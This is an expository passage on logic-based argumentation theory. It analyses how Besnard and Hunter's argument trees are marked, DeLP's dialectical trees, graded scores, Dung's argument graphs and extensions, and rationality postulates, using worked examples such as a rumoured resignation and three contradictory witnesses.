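Even a complete tree does not contain every reply. If an argument B is a canonical undercut of an argument A, then some subset of A's premises supports a canonical undercut of B. So every leaf below the root can be answered by at least one canonical undercut, and it is a leaf only because condition 2 excludes them all.

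Of the two Jones trees, the one for ¬q ends with the argument that Jones has resigned, and the one for q ends with the argument that he is still a member. These arguments contradict each other, and which one comes last depends only on whose argument is at the root. Besnard and Hunter make the same point about the chicken and the egg. The farmer's argument is at the bottom of the dairyman's tree, but they write that this does not mean he "has the last word", and they regard the dispute as unresolved. Any verdict has to come from a separate rule for marking the nodes.

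They regard each node below the root as the start of an implicit series of related arguments, and hold that a reader can reconstruct the omitted replies from the premises already on the branch. But the tree no longer fully shows which arguments attack which. Suppose that A₂ attacks A₁, A₃ attacks A₂, A₄ attacks A₃ and A₁ attacks A₄, so that they form a ring. A tree with A₁ at its root can follow the attacks down to A₄, but A₁ cannot appear again below A₄, so the tree does not record that A₁ attacks A₄.

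A reply can also appear on one branch and be missing from another where it would be equally relevant. In an example from the book, a Mr Scoundrel may or may not propose to a Ms Shy. Rule A is that if he proposes only if he finds out that she is rich, he has no qualms. Rule B is that if he proposes only if she looks attractive, he does have qualms. He finds out that she is rich, she looks attractive, and he does not propose. As material conditionals, both "only if" statements are true simply because he does not propose. The tree for the claim that he has no qualms is:

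- He finds out that she is rich, and rule A holds, so he has no qualms.
  - She looks attractive, and rule B holds, so he has qualms.
    - He does not propose, and rule A holds, so he has no qualms.
  - He does not propose, and rule B holds, so he has qualms.

The reply "he does not propose, so he has no qualms" contradicts both objections. Below the objection about her looks, it adds the new premise that he does not propose. The other objection already contains that premise, so a canonical reply to it needs only rule A. Because rule A is already in the root, the tree leaves that objection unanswered.

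## Marking the tree: defeated, undefeated and warranted

An argument tree sets out the objections to an argument and the replies to them. To decide whether the argument is warranted, we apply a marking rule that starts at the leaves and works back to the root. The rule is short, but most of its problems arise at the ends of the branches, where the tree stops even though someone could still reply.

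### The rule and the judge function

Besnard and Hunter state the rule in *Argumentation Based on Classical Logic*, where they call it "a widely used criterion in argumentation theory". Every node of a tree T gets one of two marks, U for undefeated or D for defeated:

- If some child of a node has the mark U, the node has the mark D.
- Otherwise, the node has the mark U.

The judge function then judges the whole tree by the mark of its root. Judge(T) = Warranted if the root is marked U, and Judge(T) = Unwarranted if it is marked D. A claim is warranted if at least one of its trees is warranted.

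The same rule applies to objections and replies. A node is undefeated only if all its children are defeated, so a single undefeated child is enough to defeat it. A leaf has no children, so it is always undefeated. Since every tree is finite, the marks of the leaves determine all the others, up to the root.

In the tree about mobile phones, the three replies (about phone masts, hands-free use and hot baths) are leaves and therefore undefeated. Each of them defeats the objection that phones emit strong radiation. This is the only objection to the argument that phones are safe for children, so that argument is undefeated and its tree is warranted. Any one of the three replies would be enough for this result.

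The only two nodes in the dairyman's tree are his argument that the egg came first and the farmer's objection. The objection is undefeated, so the tree is unwarranted. The farmer's tree has the same shape and is unwarranted too. This agrees with Besnard and Hunter's view that the dispute is unresolved, even though the farmer's objection is the last argument in the dairyman's tree.

Modgil and Caminada (2009), in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, use nearly the same principles for graphs of arguments. One can accept an argument only if one can reject all its counterarguments, and reject it only if one can accept at least one of them. They report that students find these principles easier than the usual definitions in terms of sets. They add a third label, "undecided", for arguments that one can neither accept nor reject. Tree marking has no such label.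 It still reaches a result because every branch ends, but it must decide a deadlock in favour of one side.

### Simon Jones, with and without the rumour

These are the marks for the editor's claim that the paper need not keep quiet:

- ⟨{p, p → ¬q}, ¬q⟩: he is a member, so we need not keep quiet. **Defeated**
  - ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ◇⟩: he has resigned, so your premises are not both true. **Undefeated**

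So ¬q is unwarranted. The colleague's claim q is unwarranted as well, because her argument has the undefeated child ⟨{p}, ◇⟩.

Very little is warranted in this knowledge base. Its only minimal conflict is {p, r, r → ¬p}. If an argument uses any of these three formulas, the rest of the conflict forms an undercut, and nobody can answer that undercut with a new formula. The warranted claims are therefore those that follow from the other two formulas, p → ¬q and ¬p → q, which together imply that either Jones is a member or the paper must keep quiet, but not both.

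This is more cautious than Rescher and Manor's inevitable consequence, which accepts whatever follows from every maximal consistent subset. The claim p ∨ r, that Jones is a member or has resigned, follows from all three subsets. It is still unwarranted, because the only arguments for it are from p and from r, and both have unanswered objections.

Now add two formulas to Δ:

- s: the news of the resignation was only a rumour.
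- s → ¬r: if the news was only a rumour, Jones has not resigned.

This creates a second minimal conflict, {r, s, s → ¬r}, and the objection to the editor's argument now has a reply:

- ⟨{p, p → ¬q}, ¬q⟩: he is a member, so we need not keep quiet. **Undefeated**
  - ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ◇⟩: he has resigned, so your premises are not both true. **Defeated**
    - ⟨{s, s → ¬r}, ◇⟩: that was only a rumour, so *your* premises are not both true. **Undefeated**

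The claim ¬q is now warranted. Restoring an argument by defeating its defeater is called reinstatement. The new formulas refer to neither membership nor privacy, so they add nothing to the editor's own case and only remove the objection to it.

The colleague's tree gets worse, because the rumour is a further objection to her argument:

- ⟨{r, r → ¬p, ¬p → q}, q⟩: he has resigned, so he is not a member, so we must keep quiet. **Defeated**
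  - ⟨{p}, ◇⟩: he is a member. **Undefeated**
  - ⟨{s, s → ¬r}, ◇⟩: the resignation was only a rumour. **Undefeated**

Another piece of news can reverse the editor's success. Suppose that the Speaker's office has confirmed the resignation (t), and that a confirmed resignation is not just a rumour (t → ¬s). The editor's tree now has a fourth level, where the confirmation defeats the rumour. The resignation is therefore undefeated again, and ¬q is unwarranted. The colleague does not succeed either, because ⟨{p}, ◇⟩ still defeats her argument.

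A mark belongs to a node in a particular tree, not to the argument itself. In the original knowledge base, the argument from {r, r → ¬p} is undefeated as a child of the editor's argument. But if it is the root of its own tree, built to find out whether Jones has ceased to be a member, it has the child ⟨{p}, ◇⟩ and is defeated. It lacked this child in the first tree only because the editor had already used p. García and Simari note in *Defeasible Logic Programming* that, in their trees too, the subtree rooted at a node is not always the tree one would build for that node's argument. An undefeated objection to the root therefore defeats it, even if the objection is not itself warranted.

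### Why the rumour prevails

A report of a rumour can overcome a report of a resignation even though no formula in Δ has priority over another. But from {r, s, s → ¬r} alone, neither r nor ¬r is warranted, because each has an argument that the other side defeats.

The formula p decides the outcome because it gives the larger knowledge base a second argument against the resignation. One argument comes from the rumour, {s, s → ¬r}, and the other from the membership, {p, r → ¬p}. The only argument for the resignation is {r}. Both arguments for ¬r are warranted, and r is the only one of the seven formulas in Δ that is not warranted.

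The marking rule works like a majority vote when every argument for a claim conflicts with every argument against it, there are no other conflicts, and no arguments share premises. Suppose there are m arguments for the claim and k against it. On any branch, the two sides take turns using arguments that have not yet appeared there, and the side that runs out first loses. The side at the root moves first, so it needs at least one more argument than the other side to win. An argument for the claim is therefore warranted exactly when m > k. In a tie, neither side is warranted.

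This might be defensible if the arguments are independent. But Besnard and Hunter treat differently worded formulas as separate entries, and then a mere copy can decide the matter. Let Δ = {a, ¬a}, so that neither a nor ¬a is warranted, and add the formula a ∧ a:

- ⟨{a}, a⟩ **Undefeated**
  - ⟨{¬a}, ◇⟩ **Defeated**
    - ⟨{a ∧ a}, ◇⟩ **Undefeated**

The reply contains a formula that is new to the branch, so the tree admits it and *a* becomes warranted. Entering exactly the same formula again would have no effect, because Δ is a set. Rewording a report can therefore change the verdict, which makes it much harder to accept Besnard and Hunter's defence of such variants, that whoever listed them must have had a reason. That defence was plausible when the variants only made the tree wider.

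### Incompatible claims and the parity effect

A stranger result appears when Δ consists of n formulas, each consistent on its own, no two of which can be true together, such as the accounts of n witnesses who all contradict each other. Nothing distinguishes one formula from another, so one would expect the same verdict for any n above 1.

Since any two formulas are inconsistent, a support can contain at most one of them. Each formula is a canonical undercut of every argument that uses one of the others. If the root uses one formula, it has n − 1 children, each of these has n − 2 children, and so on until a branch has used all n formulas. All nodes on the same level have the same number of children, so they have the same mark. The nodes on level n are leaves and undefeated, those on level n − 1 are defeated, those on level n − 2 are undefeated, and the marks keep alternating up to the root:

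| Number of formulas | Nodes in each tree | Mark of the root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | undefeated |
| 2 | 2 | defeated |
| 3 | 5 | undefeated |
| 4 | 16 | defeated |
| 5 | 65 | undefeated |

The root is undefeated exactly when n is odd. With two witnesses, marking accepts neither account. With three, it accepts all of them.

It follows that a claim and its negation can both be warranted. Let Δ = {β, δ ∧ ¬β, ¬δ ∧ ¬β}. According to one witness, Jones was at home on Monday evening (β). Another says that he was out and with his lawyer (δ ∧ ¬β), and another that he was out but not with his lawyer (¬δ ∧ ¬β). This is the tree for β:

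- ⟨{β}, β⟩: he was at home. **Undefeated**
  - ⟨{δ ∧ ¬β}, ◇⟩: he was out with his lawyer. **Defeated**
    - ⟨{¬δ ∧ ¬β}, ◇⟩: he was out without his lawyer. **Undefeated**
  - ⟨{¬δ ∧ ¬β}, ◇⟩: he was out without his lawyer. **Defeated**
    - ⟨{δ ∧ ¬β}, ◇⟩: he was out with his lawyer. **Undefeated**

And this is one of the two trees for ¬β:

- ⟨{δ ∧ ¬β}, ¬β⟩: he was out with his lawyer, so he was not at home. **Undefeated**
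  - ⟨{β}, ◇⟩: he was at home. **Defeated**
    - ⟨{¬δ ∧ ¬β}, ◇⟩: he was out without his lawyer. **Undefeated**
  - ⟨{¬δ ∧ ¬β}, ◇⟩: he was out without his lawyer. **Defeated**
    - ⟨{β}, ◇⟩: he was at home. **Undefeated**

Both roots are undefeated, so it is warranted both that Jones was at home and that he was not. By the same reasoning, δ and ¬δ are both warranted.

Besnard and Hunter use almost this knowledge base, with the additional formula β → α. They observe that every objection to the argument for α is defeated, yet no set of arguments that can defend itself, in Dung's sense, contains the argument for α. They present this as a difference between two methods of evaluation, but it looks more like a defect in one of them, since ¬β is warranted from the same formulas.

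The cause is the ban on repetition. One branch of the first tree ends with the witness who says that Jones was out without his lawyer. Both of the other witnesses contradict him, but each has already appeared on the branch, and condition 2 keeps them from appearing again. The marking rule treats this leaf the same as one that has no counterarguments. Every leaf below the root is unanswered only because of condition 2, so the verdict depends on whose turn it was when the formulas ran out.

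One can't simply lift the ban, because the branches would then go on forever and there would be no leaves from which to start marking.

### Dialectical trees

García and Simari's Defeasible Logic Programming, or DeLP, uses the same marks but sets stricter conditions for entering a tree. A DeLP program contains facts, strict rules such as "all penguins are birds", and defeasible rules such as "birds usually fly". The facts and strict rules must not contradict each other, and no argument can attack what follows from them alone. An argument is a minimal set of defeasible rules that, together with the facts and strict rules, yields a conclusion without a contradiction.

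DeLP also compares arguments, by default according to how specific they are. A counterargument is a proper defeater if it is better than the part of the argument it attacks, a blocking defeater if neither is better, and not a defeater if it is worse.

García and Simari call the tree of defeaters a dialectical tree and each of its branches an argumentation line. The supporting arguments in a line are the root and every second argument after it, and the others are the interfering arguments. A line is acceptable if it meets four conditions:

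1. It is finite.
2. The supporting arguments are jointly consistent with the facts and strict rules, and so are the interfering arguments. García and Simari call this concordance.
3. No argument repeats an earlier argument in the line or a part of one.
4. If an argument is a blocking defeater of the one before it, only a proper defeater may answer it.

Concordance addresses the problem with the witnesses. García and Simari consider a line in which a later supporting argument contradicts the first argument. One could allow this reply and forbid only the repetition that would follow it, which leaves the first argument undefeated, or forbid the reply itself, which leaves the first argument defeated. They forbid the reply because they think the fallacy lies there and not in the repetition. For example, a speaker who says that Jones was at home should not be able to defend this by saying that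 Jones was out without his lawyer.

To apply the condition to Besnard and Hunter's trees, one can require the premises on the odd levels of each branch to be jointly consistent, and likewise those on the even levels. With n mutually incompatible formulas, a node on the third level would always contradict the root, so no tree has a third level. For any n above 1, the root then has n − 1 undefeated children and is defeated. No formula is warranted, so the result no longer depends on whether n is odd or even.

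DeLP itself needs the condition for a similar reason. In one of García and Simari's examples, three arguments form a ring. C, which supports "not p", defeats B, which supports p; A defeats C, and B defeats A. With only a ban on repetition, A would reinstate B, and B would reinstate C, so both p and "not p" would be warranted. But A relies on a statement f, and a strict rule makes p false if f is true, so A and B cannot be on the same side. B and C cannot be on the same side either, because their conclusions contradict. Both lines therefore stop after two arguments, and both B and C are defeated.

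The condition does not change the result in the rumour example. The editor's premises {p, p → ¬q} and the reply {s, s → ¬r} can all be true together, so the condition allows the reply and ¬q is still warranted. In *Belief Revision in Structured Probabilistic Argumentation*, Shakarian, Simari and Falappa (2014) state a version of the condition for an extension of DeLP with presumptions, which are disputable facts. The presumptions on the even levels of a tree must be consistent with one another, and so must those on the odd levels. They note that one literal may then have several trees, because different arguments for it can make contradictory assumptions.

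Concordance does not rule out contradictory verdicts in general, however, at least not when one adds it to classical argument trees. The story of Mr Scoundrel and Ms Shy is a counterexample. Rule A leads to the conclusion that he has no qualms and rule B to the conclusion that he does, and the fact that he does not propose is enough to trigger either. The tree for "no qualms" examined earlier started from her wealth and is unwarranted. But there is another argument for the same claim:

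- He does not propose, and rule A holds, so he has no qualms. **Undefeated**
  - Rule B holds, so your premises are not both true. **Defeated**
    - He knows that she is rich, she looks attractive, and rule A holds, so rule B is false. **Undefeated**

The premises on the first and third levels are consistent, so the branch satisfies concordance. Exchanging the two rules gives an equally good tree for the claim that he does have qualms:

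- He does not propose, and rule B holds, so he has qualms. **Undefeated**
  - Rule A holds, so your premises are not both true. **Defeated**
    - He knows that she is rich, she looks attractive, and rule B holds, so rule A is false. **Undefeated**

Both claims are warranted. The conflict is between the two rules, and both sides can appeal to all the facts. But each fact is new only once on a branch, so whoever starts the tree can use the facts twice, first that he does not propose and then that she is rich and attractive. The opponent may not answer with rule B again.

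The fourth condition of DeLP is meant to prevent majority voting. García and Simari illustrate it with Hobbes, who is a tiger, a baby and a pet. Tigers are usually dangerous, while babies and pets usually are not, and none of the three arguments is better than another. If the argument from "pet" could counter the argument from "tiger", it would reinstate the argument from "baby". García and Simari object that this would amount to preferring two arguments over one. In DeLP the line stops at "tiger", and it is undecided whether Hobbes is dangerous. Under Besnard and Hunter's rule, applied to the corresponding classical formulas, it is warranted that he is not dangerous.

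If this condition were added to classical trees, no branch could have more than two nodes, because Besnard and Hunter do not rank their formulas and every undercut would be a blocking defeater. That would prevent contradictory verdicts, but an argument would be undefeated only if it had no counterargument, so the rumour could no longer help the editor. The condition makes sense in DeLP because some defeaters there are better than their targets.

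DeLP allows some replies that are themselves in dispute. In García and Simari's example, people in Chicago usually have a gun, but pacifists in Chicago usually do not. Quakers are usually pacifists, and Republicans usually are not. Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago. The more specific argument that he is a pacifist and so has no gun defeats the argument that he has one. The argument that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican then blocks the argument from pacifism. So DeLP concludes that Nixon has a gun, although it leaves open whether he is a pacifist. In several other systems, the blocked argument from pacifism still prevents that conclusion. Following Makinson and Schlechta, García and Simari call it a "zombie argument" because it is neither alive nor fully dead.

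### Weighing the trees for and against a claim

A single tree shows whether one argument survives. Assessing a claim requires its argument structure, which consists of all the trees for the claim and all the trees for its negation.

Besnard and Hunter's example about the credit of a country called Landia uses predicate logic but works in the same way. Landia has an unstable government and excessive public spending, and either one makes a country a credit risk. But its currency is strong, and countries with strong currencies are not credit risks. Landia is also a strong democracy with a recent election, which implies that its government is not unstable, and it exports a lot of oil at rising prices, which implies that its spending is not excessive.

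There is one tree for the claim that Landia is not a credit risk:

- Its currency is strong, so it is not a credit risk. **Undefeated**
  - Its government is unstable, so it is a credit risk. **Defeated**
    - It is a strong democracy with a recent election, so its government is not unstable. **Undefeated**
  - Its spending is excessive, so it is a credit risk. **Defeated**
    - It exports oil at rising prices, so its spending is not excessive. **Undefeated**

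(Below the root, each claim is strictly just that the premises of the parent are not all true.) There are two trees for the claim that Landia is a credit risk. One of them starts with the unstable government:

- Its government is unstable, so it is a credit risk. **Defeated**
  - It is a strong democracy with a recent election, so its government is not unstable. **Undefeated**
  - Its currency is strong, so it is not a credit risk. **Undefeated**
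    - Its spending is excessive, so it is a credit risk. **Defeated**
      - It exports oil at rising prices, so its spending is not excessive. **Undefeated**

The other tree starts with the argument about public spending, which is also unwarranted. Only the claim that Landia is not a credit risk is warranted. Two arguments oppose it and only one supports it, but it is still warranted because each opposing argument has its own objection.

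All three trees contain the same five arguments in different arrangements, but Besnard and Hunter insist that all three are needed, since each shows how the dispute bears on the argument at its root. For any tree on one side of a structure and any tree on the other, each root's premises include the premises of a canonical undercut of the other root. So the argument from the strong currency has to appear directly below both arguments for a credit risk.

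A claim can be unwarranted even if there is no tree for its negation, since an argument can have a defeater without having a rebuttal. With Δ = {α ∧ β, ¬β}, for example, there is no tree for ¬α, but α is still unwarranted.

DeLP uses the same comparison to answer queries. The answer is "yes" if the statement is warranted, "no" if its negation is, "undecided" if neither is, and "unknown" if the program does not contain the statement at all. Shakarian and colleagues similarly collect the trees for a statement in a "dialectical forest", where one undefeated root is enough to warrant the statement. If asked whether the paper must keep quiet about Jones, DeLP would answer "undecided" at first and "no" after the rumour. In the example of the three witnesses, plain tree marking would give both "yes" and "no" when asked whether Jones was at home, so a system that answers queries needs a way to exclude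 such cases.

### Graded scores

Marking gives the same verdict on an argument with one unanswered objection as on an argument with ten. In their 2001 journal article, Besnard and Hunter also propose a graded evaluation, which gives every node a number. If the children of a node have the scores x₁, …, xₖ, the score of the node is

1 / (1 + x₁ + … + xₖ).

A leaf has no children, so its score is 1. Every other score is between 0 and 1. Strong objections lower a node's score more than weak ones do, and an objection is weak if it has strong replies.

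In the original Jones example, both trees consist of a root and a leaf, so ¬q and q each score 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. With the rumour in Δ, the leaf of the editor's tree scores 1, the objection about the resignation scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and the root scores 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The colleague's argument now has two unanswered objections and scores 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3. The confirmation by the Speaker's office brings the two closer together again:

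| Knowledge base | ¬q (need not keep quiet) | q (must keep quiet) |
|---|---|---|
| Original five formulas | 1/2, unwarranted | 1/2, unwarranted |
| With the rumour | 2/3, warranted | 1/3, unwarranted |
| With the rumour and the confirmation | 3/5, unwarranted | 2/5, unwarranted |

In the last row, marking no longer distinguishes between the claims, but the scores still favour the editor. This is because the colleague faces a direct objection, that Jones is a member, which the confirmation does not counter.

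The scores can rank arguments differently from the marks. An argument with three objections, each of which has one unanswered reply, scores 1/(1 + 3/2) = 2/5 and is undefeated. An argument with a single unanswered objection scores 1/2 but is defeated, so no threshold on the scores can reproduce the marks. They disagree because a defeated objection lowers its target's score without affecting its mark. In the Landia example, the warranted argument from the strong currency scores 1/2, and the two unwarranted arguments against it score 3/8 each. The scores for a claim and its negation therefore need not add up to 1, so one should not read them as probabilities.

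Grading does avoid the alternating verdicts on incompatible claims. For one to five such claims, the scores are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 2/5 and 5/13, so adding rivals never raises an argument's score. The three witnesses' accounts each score 1/2, which is reasonable for a deadlock.

It does not protect against copies, though. With Δ = {a, ¬a}, both claims score 1/2, and adding a ∧ a raises a to 2/3 and lowers ¬a to 1/3. If three newspapers reword one agency report, the score of an argument they contradict can fall from 1/2 after the first newspaper to 1/4 after the third, while the argument stays marked as defeated throughout.

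## Evaluating the same arguments as a graph

Many of the odd results of tree marking come from the ban on repetition. Dung's 1995 method doesn't need this ban, because each argument appears only once, in a graph that records every attack and may contain cycles. The next step is to find sets of arguments that can be accepted together. For classical arguments, this removes some of the anomalies of marking, but the accepted arguments may now contradict one another.

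### Argument graphs and extensions

An argument graph consists of a set of arguments and an attack relation between them. Let E be a set of arguments in the graph.

- E is conflict-free if its members attack neither themselves nor one another.
- E defends an argument A if everything that attacks A has an attacker in E.
- E is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- E is complete if it is admissible and contains every argument that it defends.

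An extension is a set of arguments that one can accept together under a stated rule. Dung's main rules are these:

- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set. To find it, start with the arguments that have no attackers, add the arguments they defend, and continue until there is nothing left to add.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
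- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Every graph has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension. Every stable extension is also preferred, but some graphs have no stable extension.

*Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* illustrates the definitions with a medical decision. A doctor can treat a patient with diuretics or with beta blockers but not with both, so the arguments for the two treatments attack each other. If there are no other arguments, the grounded extension is empty and there are two preferred extensions, one for each treatment, both of which are stable. If the patient has emphysema, that is a reason not to give beta blockers. The argument from emphysema has no attackers, and it defends the argument for diuretics by attacking the argument for beta blockers. The arguments from emphysema and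 for diuretics then form the grounded extension, which is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

Preferred and stable extensions can differ when an odd number of arguments attack each other in a ring. In a reduced version of an example by Amgoud and Besnard, c attacks b, b attacks e, and e attacks c. Two other arguments, a and d, attack each other, and d also attacks c.

If we accept d, we can reject a and c. Then b has no remaining attacker, and b attacks e, so {b, d} is a stable extension. If we accept a instead, we reject d but no member of the ring. We can't add any member of the ring to a, because each can be defended only by an argument that it conflicts with. So {a} is preferred but not stable, and the ring on its own would have no stable extension.

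When a graph has several extensions, we need a further rule to decide which claims to accept. Amgoud and Besnard accept a claim if every extension contains an argument for it, even if the argument differs from one extension to another.

### Building the graph from Δ

Dung's definitions do not depend on what the arguments contain. Arieli and colleagues point out that this makes properties such as consistency and deductive closure hard to study, which is one reason to build the graph from a logic. The nodes are then all the arguments from a knowledge base Δ, and one kind of counterargument serves as the attack relation.

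This graph is infinite, but arguments with the same attackers and the same targets can share a node. With direct undercut as the attack relation, the tutorial's graph for Δ = {a, b, ¬a ∨ ¬b} has only nine nodes. One can also restrict the graph to the arguments of interest, their attackers, the attackers of those attackers, and so on. Dropping the other arguments does not affect whether the arguments of interest are accepted.

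An argument can occur at several nodes of a tree and have a different mark at each. In the graph it has one node, and the arguments that defend it must be compatible with it. This matters in Besnard and Hunter's example, which adds β → α to the accounts of the three witnesses who disagree about where Jones was on Monday evening, so that Δ = {β, β → α, δ ∧ ¬β, ¬δ ∧ ¬β}. Let α stand for "Jones missed Monday's vote". The argument for α is that he was at home and so missed the vote, and the objections are that he was out with his lawyer and that he was out without his lawyer.

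In the tree, each of the two objections defeats the other, so the root, the argument about the vote, is undefeated. In a graph with the same three arguments as nodes, the objections attack each other and both attack the root. The only argument that could defend the root against one objection is the other objection, which also attacks the root. Hence no admissible set contains the root, even though each of its defeaters is defeated.

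This result depends on using only the three arguments in the tree. Δ also yields ⟨{β}, ¬(δ ∧ ¬β)⟩, "he was at home, so he was not out with his lawyer", and a similar reply to the other objection. The tree excludes both replies because β is already in the root. In a graph of all the arguments from Δ, both objections can be answered using the root's premises, so the arguments from {β, β → α} form an admissible set. The other two witnesses' accounts can be defended in the same way. Some preferred extensions therefore contain an argument for α and others don't, so we should not accept α. This seems the right verdict on three witnesses who contradict each other, and the result would be the same with four.

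### Stable extensions and maximal consistent subsets

Cayrol's 1995 theorem identifies the stable extensions when the attack relation is direct undercut. For any subset S of Δ, let Arg(S) be the set of all arguments whose premises are in S. The stable extensions are exactly the sets Arg(S) where S is a maximal consistent subset of Δ, and different maximal consistent subsets give different extensions.

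One half of the proof shows that Arg(S) is stable if S is a maximal consistent subset:

1. Arg(S) is conflict-free. If one of its arguments attacked another, S would entail the negation of one of its own members.
2. Any argument outside Arg(S) has a premise φ that is not in S. Since S is maximal, S ∪ {φ} is inconsistent, so S entails ¬φ.
3. A minimal subset of S that entails ¬φ is therefore the support of an argument in Arg(S) that attacks the outside argument.

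The other half shows that there are no further stable extensions. Its main step also appears in *Tuning Logical Argumentation Frameworks* (Arieli, Borg and Straßer, 2020). Let E be a preferred extension, and let S be the set of all premises of the arguments in E.

1. Suppose that S is inconsistent. Then it contains a minimal inconsistent set {φ₁, …, φₙ}, and A = ⟨{φ₁, …, φₙ₋₁}, ¬φₙ⟩ is an argument.
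2. Any attacker of A denies one of the premises φ₁, …, φₙ₋₁. Some member of E uses the same premise, so the attacker also attacks E, and E attacks it in return.
3. E therefore defends A. A preferred extension contains every argument it defends, so A is in E.
4. But A attacks the members of E that use φₙ, and E is conflict-free. So S must be consistent after all.
5. S is then part of some maximal consistent subset M, and E is part of Arg(M). Since Arg(M) is admissible and E is not part of a larger admissible set, E = Arg(M). ∎

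Every stable extension is preferred, so the proof covers the stable extensions too. It also shows that, under direct undercut, every preferred extension is stable.

Take the seven formulas about Simon Jones that include the rumour. Their minimal conflicts are {p, r, r → ¬p} and {r, s, s → ¬r}. A maximal consistent subset has to break both conflicts without leaving out more than necessary, and there are five ways to do so:

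| Formulas left out | Is Jones a member? | Has he resigned? | Must we keep quiet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | yes | no | no |
| p and s | no | yes | yes |
| p and s → ¬r | no | yes | yes |
| r → ¬p and s | yes | yes | no |
| r → ¬p and s → ¬r | yes | yes | no |

The graph therefore has five stable extensions. Three contain an argument that the paper need not keep quiet and the other two contain an argument that it must, so we accept neither claim. In the tree, by contrast, the rumour was enough to make the editor's claim warranted.

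The two methods disagree because the graph contains the reply ⟨{r, s → ¬r}, ¬s⟩ ("he has resigned, so the news was not only a rumour"). The tree omits this reply because its premises have already appeared on the branch. The graph's verdict is defensible, because nothing in Δ is a reason to trust the formula about the rumour more than the one about the resignation. But people who hear "that was only a rumour" usually take it as a correction of the earlier news, and the tree's verdict is closer to that reading.

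The table also casts doubt on whether r is the obvious formula to reject. Marking left only r unwarranted among the seven formulas, yet r is in four of the five subsets, and each of the other disputed formulas is in only three. But the subset without r leaves out one formula, while the others leave out two. Anyone who wants to give up as few formulas as possible will choose that subset and reach the same result as the tree, but the definition of a stable extension does not consider how many formulas are left out.

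The grounded extension is more cautious. Under direct undercut, it consists of the arguments whose premises are all free formulas, Amgoud and Besnard's term for formulas in no minimal conflict. These arguments have no attackers, so the grounded extension contains them. The grounded extension is also part of every stable extension, so the premises of its arguments belong to every maximal consistent subset. Only free formulas do, so it contains no other arguments. For Jones, the free formulas are p → ¬q and ¬p → q, with or without the rumour.

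### The rationality postulates

Cayrol's theorem guarantees that the accepted arguments are consistent, but only for direct undercut. In 2007, Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed general conditions, known as rationality postulates, that the accepted conclusions should satisfy. They had in mind systems that contain both strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which can have exceptions.

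In *Rationality Postulates*, Caminada illustrates the problem using the example of John, who wears a ring and often goes to nightclubs. The defeasible rules are that people who wear a ring are usually married and that regular nightclubbers are usually bachelors. The strict rules are that a married man has a spouse and that a bachelor does not.

Suppose that two arguments attack each other only if one reaches the negation of a conclusion of the other. The argument that John has a spouse and the argument that he has none then attack each other, and the grounded extension contains neither. But it does contain the arguments that he is married and that he is a bachelor, because no argument concludes that he is not married or not a bachelor. The result violates two of the following three postulates:

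- Direct consistency: the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
- Closure: the accepted conclusions include everything that follows from them by the strict rules.
- Indirect consistency: the accepted conclusions remain free of contradiction after one has applied all the strict rules to them.

John's case satisfies direct consistency but not closure or indirect consistency. If arguments can attack only conclusions that a defeasible rule produces, the case contains no attacks. Direct consistency then fails too, because the conclusions that he has a spouse and that he has none are both accepted.

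One remedy is to add the reversed strict rules that someone without a spouse is not married and that someone with a spouse is not a bachelor. These rules allow arguments directly against the premises that John is married and that he is a bachelor. In *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, Cramer and Friese (2026) build closure into the evaluation. They record which arguments jointly support a conclusion through a strict rule, and anyone who accepts all of those arguments must also accept the conclusion. Their method is for systems with defeasible rules. Classical argumentation doesn't need it, because the attack relation alone can secure closure there.

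Amgoud and Besnard restate the postulates for ordinary logics. Consistency requires that the claims in each extension can all be true together. Closure requires each extension to contain an argument for everything its claims entail. Amgoud and Besnard add three more conditions, including free precedence, which requires every extension to contain all the arguments built from free formulas.

Classical logic already contains the reversed rules, since m → h and ¬h entail ¬m. It can still violate the postulates if the attack relation is unsuitable.

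### A three-way conflict

Let Δ = {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)}, where p stands for "Ann got the job" and q for "Bob got the job". The last formula means that they did not both get it. Any two of these formulas can be true together, but not all three.

Let E be the set of all arguments from Δ with at most one premise. It contains arguments for p, for q and for ¬(p ∧ q), so its claims conflict. It also violates closure, because no argument with one premise has the claim p ∧ q. A good attack relation should therefore prevent E from being admissible.

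Rebuttal does not prevent it. Two arguments can rebut each other only if their premises conflict, and no two formulas in Δ conflict, so E is conflict-free. E also defends its members because rebuttal is symmetric, so each member rebuts any argument that rebuts it. For example, ⟨{q, ¬(p ∧ q)}, ¬p⟩ rebuts ⟨{p}, p⟩, and ⟨{p}, p⟩ rebuts it in return. E is therefore admissible.

Canonical undercut fails as well, even though it is not symmetric. The argument ⟨{q, ¬(p ∧ q)}, ¬p⟩ is also a canonical undercut of ⟨{p}, p⟩: Bob got the job and only one of them could, so Ann did not get it. Ann's side can answer with ⟨{p}, ¬(q ∧ ¬(p ∧ q))⟩, which belongs to E because it has a single premise: Ann got the job, so it cannot be true both that Bob got it and that only one of them did. Each of the three formulas likewise entails that the other two are not both true. Every argument outside E has two premises,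 so E attacks all of them and is therefore stable as well as admissible.

E is not admissible under direct undercut. The argument ⟨{p, q}, p ∧ q⟩ directly undercuts ⟨{¬(p ∧ q)}, ¬(p ∧ q)⟩, because its claim is equivalent to the negation of the premise ¬(p ∧ q). To defend the attacked argument, E would have to contain an argument for ¬p or ¬q, but no single formula in Δ entails either. The stable extensions under direct undercut correspond to {p, q}, {p, ¬(p ∧ q)} and {q, ¬(p ∧ q)}, each of which is consistent.

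A joint undercut lets an objector deny several premises together without choosing between them. This was useful earlier, but it causes the trouble here, because every objection to E can be answered by denying a conjunction, without settling which of the three formulas is false. A direct undercut requires choosing one formula to deny.

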